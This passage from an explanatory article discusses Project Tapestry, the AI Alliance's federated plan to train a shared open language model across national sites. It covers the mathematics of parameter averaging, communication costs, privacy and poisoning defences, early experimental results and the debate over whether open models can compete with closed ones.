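Here $w_k$ is the value of a parameter after training at site $k$, $n_k$ is the amount of data at that site and $n$ is the total. Suppose a parameter starts at 0.50. A site with 30 billion tokens trains it up to 0.60, and a site with 10 billion trains it down to 0.40. The new value is

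$$0.75 \times 0.60 + 0.25 \times 0.40 = 0.55$$

Averaging the changes gives the same result, since three quarters of +0.10 plus one quarter of −0.10 is +0.05.

With equal weights the two changes would have cancelled out, so the choice of weights is partly political. Weighting by data would give India more influence than Bhutan over every parameter, while equal weights would give a site with a small amount of poor text as much influence as one with a national archive. Project Tapestry lists the choice of weights as an open question.

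### Where averaging goes wrong

When sites have very different data, the average of their separately trained models may not work well for any of them. Suppose two sites have equal amounts of data, and a parameter $w$ gives an error of $w^2$ at the first and $9(w-10)^2$ at the second. The total error is lowest at $w = 9$, where it is 90, because the second site's error grows faster as $w$ moves away from that site's best value. If each site trains until it reaches its own best value, they send back 0 and 10. The average is 5, where the total error is 250, and further rounds don't improve it. If the sites average after every tiny step, the second site takes larger steps and the value settles at 9.

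More frequent merging should therefore help, and it did in the AI Alliance's first experiments, where halving the number of merges while keeping the total amount of training the same made the result about a third worse. Other remedies include FedProx, which penalises a site for moving too far from the shared model, and SCAFFOLD, which corrects each site's steps for the difference between its direction and the group's.

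Frequent merging takes a lot of time. A model of 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, a site needs about 19 minutes to send that much data and another 19 to receive the new version. If a training step takes ten seconds, merging after every step would leave the machines idle more than 99% of the time. Merging after every 500 steps would mean 38 minutes of waiting for every 83 minutes of training, which is tolerable, and compressing the changes would shorten the wait.

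DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, showed that LLMs can learn well with merges about 500 steps apart. Others have since used similar methods over long distances. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, on machines on three continents. Covenant-72B, which the Templar project finished in March 2026, has 72 billion parameters and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. It is probably the largest model of this sort so far. (Google has trained larger ones across several data centres, but on its own fast network.)

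These runs suggest that Tapestry can cope with slow connections, but Covenant-72B needed about an eightieth of the computation Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. The sites in such runs usually train on the same pool of public text. Tapestry's sites would hold text in different languages on different subjects, and nobody has shown that averaging works at this scale when the data differ so much.

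Keeping data on site doesn't guarantee that they stay private. In 2019 Ligeng Zhu and colleagues reconstructed training images and text from the changes that training on them would make to a network. Their program started with random data, calculated the change those data would cause, and adjusted the data until that change matched the real one. This is harder when a site sends the combined result of thousands of steps. But the finished model might still memorise a confidential passage and repeat it to a stranger.

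One remedy, differential privacy, limits how far any single example can move the parameters and adds random noise. Another is secure aggregation, in which two sites agree on a secret number that one adds to its change and the other subtracts. The coordinator then gets the correct total without learning either site's change. If there are only two sites, each can still work out the other's change by subtracting its own from the total.

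A careless or hostile site can also corrupt the shared model. If four sites want to change a parameter by 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and a fifth sends 50, the average change is about 10. Taking the median instead gives 0.2, so the fifth site has little effect. But the median may also shut out an honest site whose data are unlike everyone else's, such as the only one with text in a particular language, and Tapestry is meant to include such sites.

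The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026) calls for reviewing each site's contribution and reversing it if necessary. That is sensible, but it conflicts with secure aggregation, which hides individual contributions. The AI Alliance also plans to use trusted execution, in which a protected part of a processor handles data that the processor's operator can't read. Running the checks there might solve the problem, but every partner would then have to trust the chip's maker.

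### Who is involved, and what they have produced

The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of about 200 organisations in which IBM plays a large part, announced Tapestry in April 2026. Christopher Nguyen, who runs the AI company Aitomatic, is its chief architect. LeCun told the UN that he had been promoting the idea for almost three years and had tried to persuade Meta's leaders to take part, but it "didn't quite fly". The Alliance plans for a board of major contributors to govern the project.

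The kickoff took place in Paris on 7 and 8 May. The Alliance put attendance at roughly 30, while Common Crawl (2026), a non-profit that collects web pages for researchers, put it at around 50. Guests included people from Switzerland's Apertus model and India's government-backed BharatGen, as well as Eric Xing, LeCun's opponent on world models. Many of the guests have made no commitment. The AI Alliance now lists five consortium members: BharatGen, Monash University in Australia, Stony Brook University in New York, Aitomatic and Flower Labs, which makes software for federated learning. Common Crawl, the privacy organisation OpenMined and the mobile industry's GSMA joined for the second round of experiments. Vietnam's leaders have said they intend to collaborate on a national model.

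Two experiments, which ended on 1 September, connected four sites in India, Australia and the United States. The partners exchanged only parameters, and training continued locally when a connection failed. In one experiment, the Indian site had faster machines than the Australian site and finished training on its data first. It had merged only a couple of updates from Australia by then, so neither site's model gained much from the other's training.

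The results on culture were weaker than the publicity suggests. *Project Tapestry expands sovereign artificial intelligence network to Vietnam and India* (2026), an October press release from the AI Alliance, reports that the teams modified an LLM to better understand Indian and Vietnamese culture. The project's own web page adds that further training on local material changed how a model answered surveys about values but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use. Such a model might answer a questionnaire as Vietnamese people would but still give a Vietnamese user American advice about a family quarrel, which would be of little use. Cultural diversity is LeCun's main reason for the plan, so this result matters more than the speed of the connections.

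By the end of November the partners had published these findings, technical documents and the code for Project Tapestry, including a working prototype of the training loop. They had not published a base model, but planned to produce a small one by the end of the year.

### Whether private data could beat the closed models

LeCun argues that a shared model could outperform closed ones because so much valuable data is private. Rishi Bal, chief executive of BharatGen, says in Free Press Journal's *No Single Tariff Can Hit Us* that it has built up more than 20 trillion tokens of its own, two thirds of what LeCun says a typical LLM trains on. At the New York event, Ronnie Falcon of OpenMined put the world's digitised data at about 180 zettabytes, some 200 million times the size of all usable public text. That figure is a weaker guide to how much useful data is private, because most of it is presumably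 video, logs and copies, which would teach an LLM little.

Private data has helped in narrower projects. Apheris, which sells federated-learning software, describes five organisations jointly training OpenFold3, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules. But all five had the same type of data and wanted the same type of prediction, which is not the case for a general LLM.

The owners of the best data also have good reasons to keep it out of a shared model. A drug company that helps train an open model helps every competitor that downloads it. Tapestry's designers allow partners to use sensitive data only in their own versions. This protects the owners, but the shared model never learns from that data. Strong privacy protection also limits what the model can learn. If no single document can affect the model much, the model can hardly learn a fact that appears in only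 one document, and such facts account for much of private data's value. Falcon recommends leaving such facts out of the model and letting the AI consult the source when someone asks a question.

Companies with closed models can also seek access to the same data. OpenMined's *Reflections on the 2026 India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a proposal called "Visit, Don't Move", under which AI companies would send their models to secure computers in a country and train them there. This is almost the same as Tapestry's arrangement, except that the company would keep the trained model.

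Computing power is a further obstacle. Analytics India Magazine reports that BharatGen has secured 13,640 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest allocation in India. Meta used up to 16,000 for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, and the leading companies have since used many more. Other partners would add their own machines, but slow connections and uneven hardware would waste some of the combined computing power. Much of AI models' recent progress in mathematics and programming has also come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which requires a great deal of computation but no data from national archives.

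LeCun's claim is therefore unlikely to hold for general ability. It is much more plausible for Vietnamese law or Indian farming, where private and local data make up most of what there is to learn. Bal seems to want something like this, since he says that India needs the most useful models, not the biggest, and that ChatGPT and Claude solve "a different class of problems". The Alliance, by contrast, insists that users will reject a local model that performs worse than the leading ones.

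### Western suppliers of open models

LeCun exaggerated when he said the credible open models are "all Chinese". In May, Schlag (2026), who helps lead Apertus, listed Meta, Google and Mistral, along with four Chinese developers, among the companies that publish their models' parameters. He also listed several projects that publish more than the parameters, including Apertus and the American institute AI2's Olmo. LeCun could fairly reply that none of these was close to the best closed models and that Meta was losing interest in Llama.

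Schlag also lists Google and Mistral among the closed developers, because they publish some models and keep others private. A country that builds on one of their open models can't be sure that the next one will be open, which partly supports LeCun's worry. But the West does have suppliers of open models, and whether they are credible depends on how good a model a country needs.

Adapting one of these models is the obvious choice for a country that wants its own assistant soon. Bodhan AI, a centre at IIT Madras, has already done this on a smaller scale by adapting an Nvidia speech model to Indian dialects and accents, according to Free Press Journal's *Bodhan AI, IIT Madras & NVIDIA Launch Open AI Models*. Tapestry also plans to start from another developer's open model, which may well be Chinese if Tapestry's engineers choose purely on performance.

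Tapestry's advantage would come later, if suppliers stopped publishing open models. Meta's retreat from Llama shows how quickly a company can change its mind, and Bal warns in Chatterjee's *Building AI models from ground up makes you competitive* that "today's open models can easily be tomorrow's closed models". In August the newsletter Interconnects also predicted that fewer companies would compete to build the best open model. A consortium that knows how to train its own models would be useful insurance, even if its first ones were mediocre.

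LeCun thinks the greatest threat to open models is regulation. In November he accused Dario Amodei of exaggerating their dangers "so that open models would be made illegal", and compared this to banning the printing press, as NDTV (2026) reports. Amodei had said in July that Anthropic had never advocated banning open models. He regards those without dangerous abilities as a public good, but fears that stronger ones could help people carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks. Users can remove an open model's safeguards fairly easily, and its makers can't withdraw it. These risks would matter little for a modest model for Vietnamese schools, but a Tapestry model that surpassed the closed ones, as LeCun hopes, would probably share their dangerous abilities.
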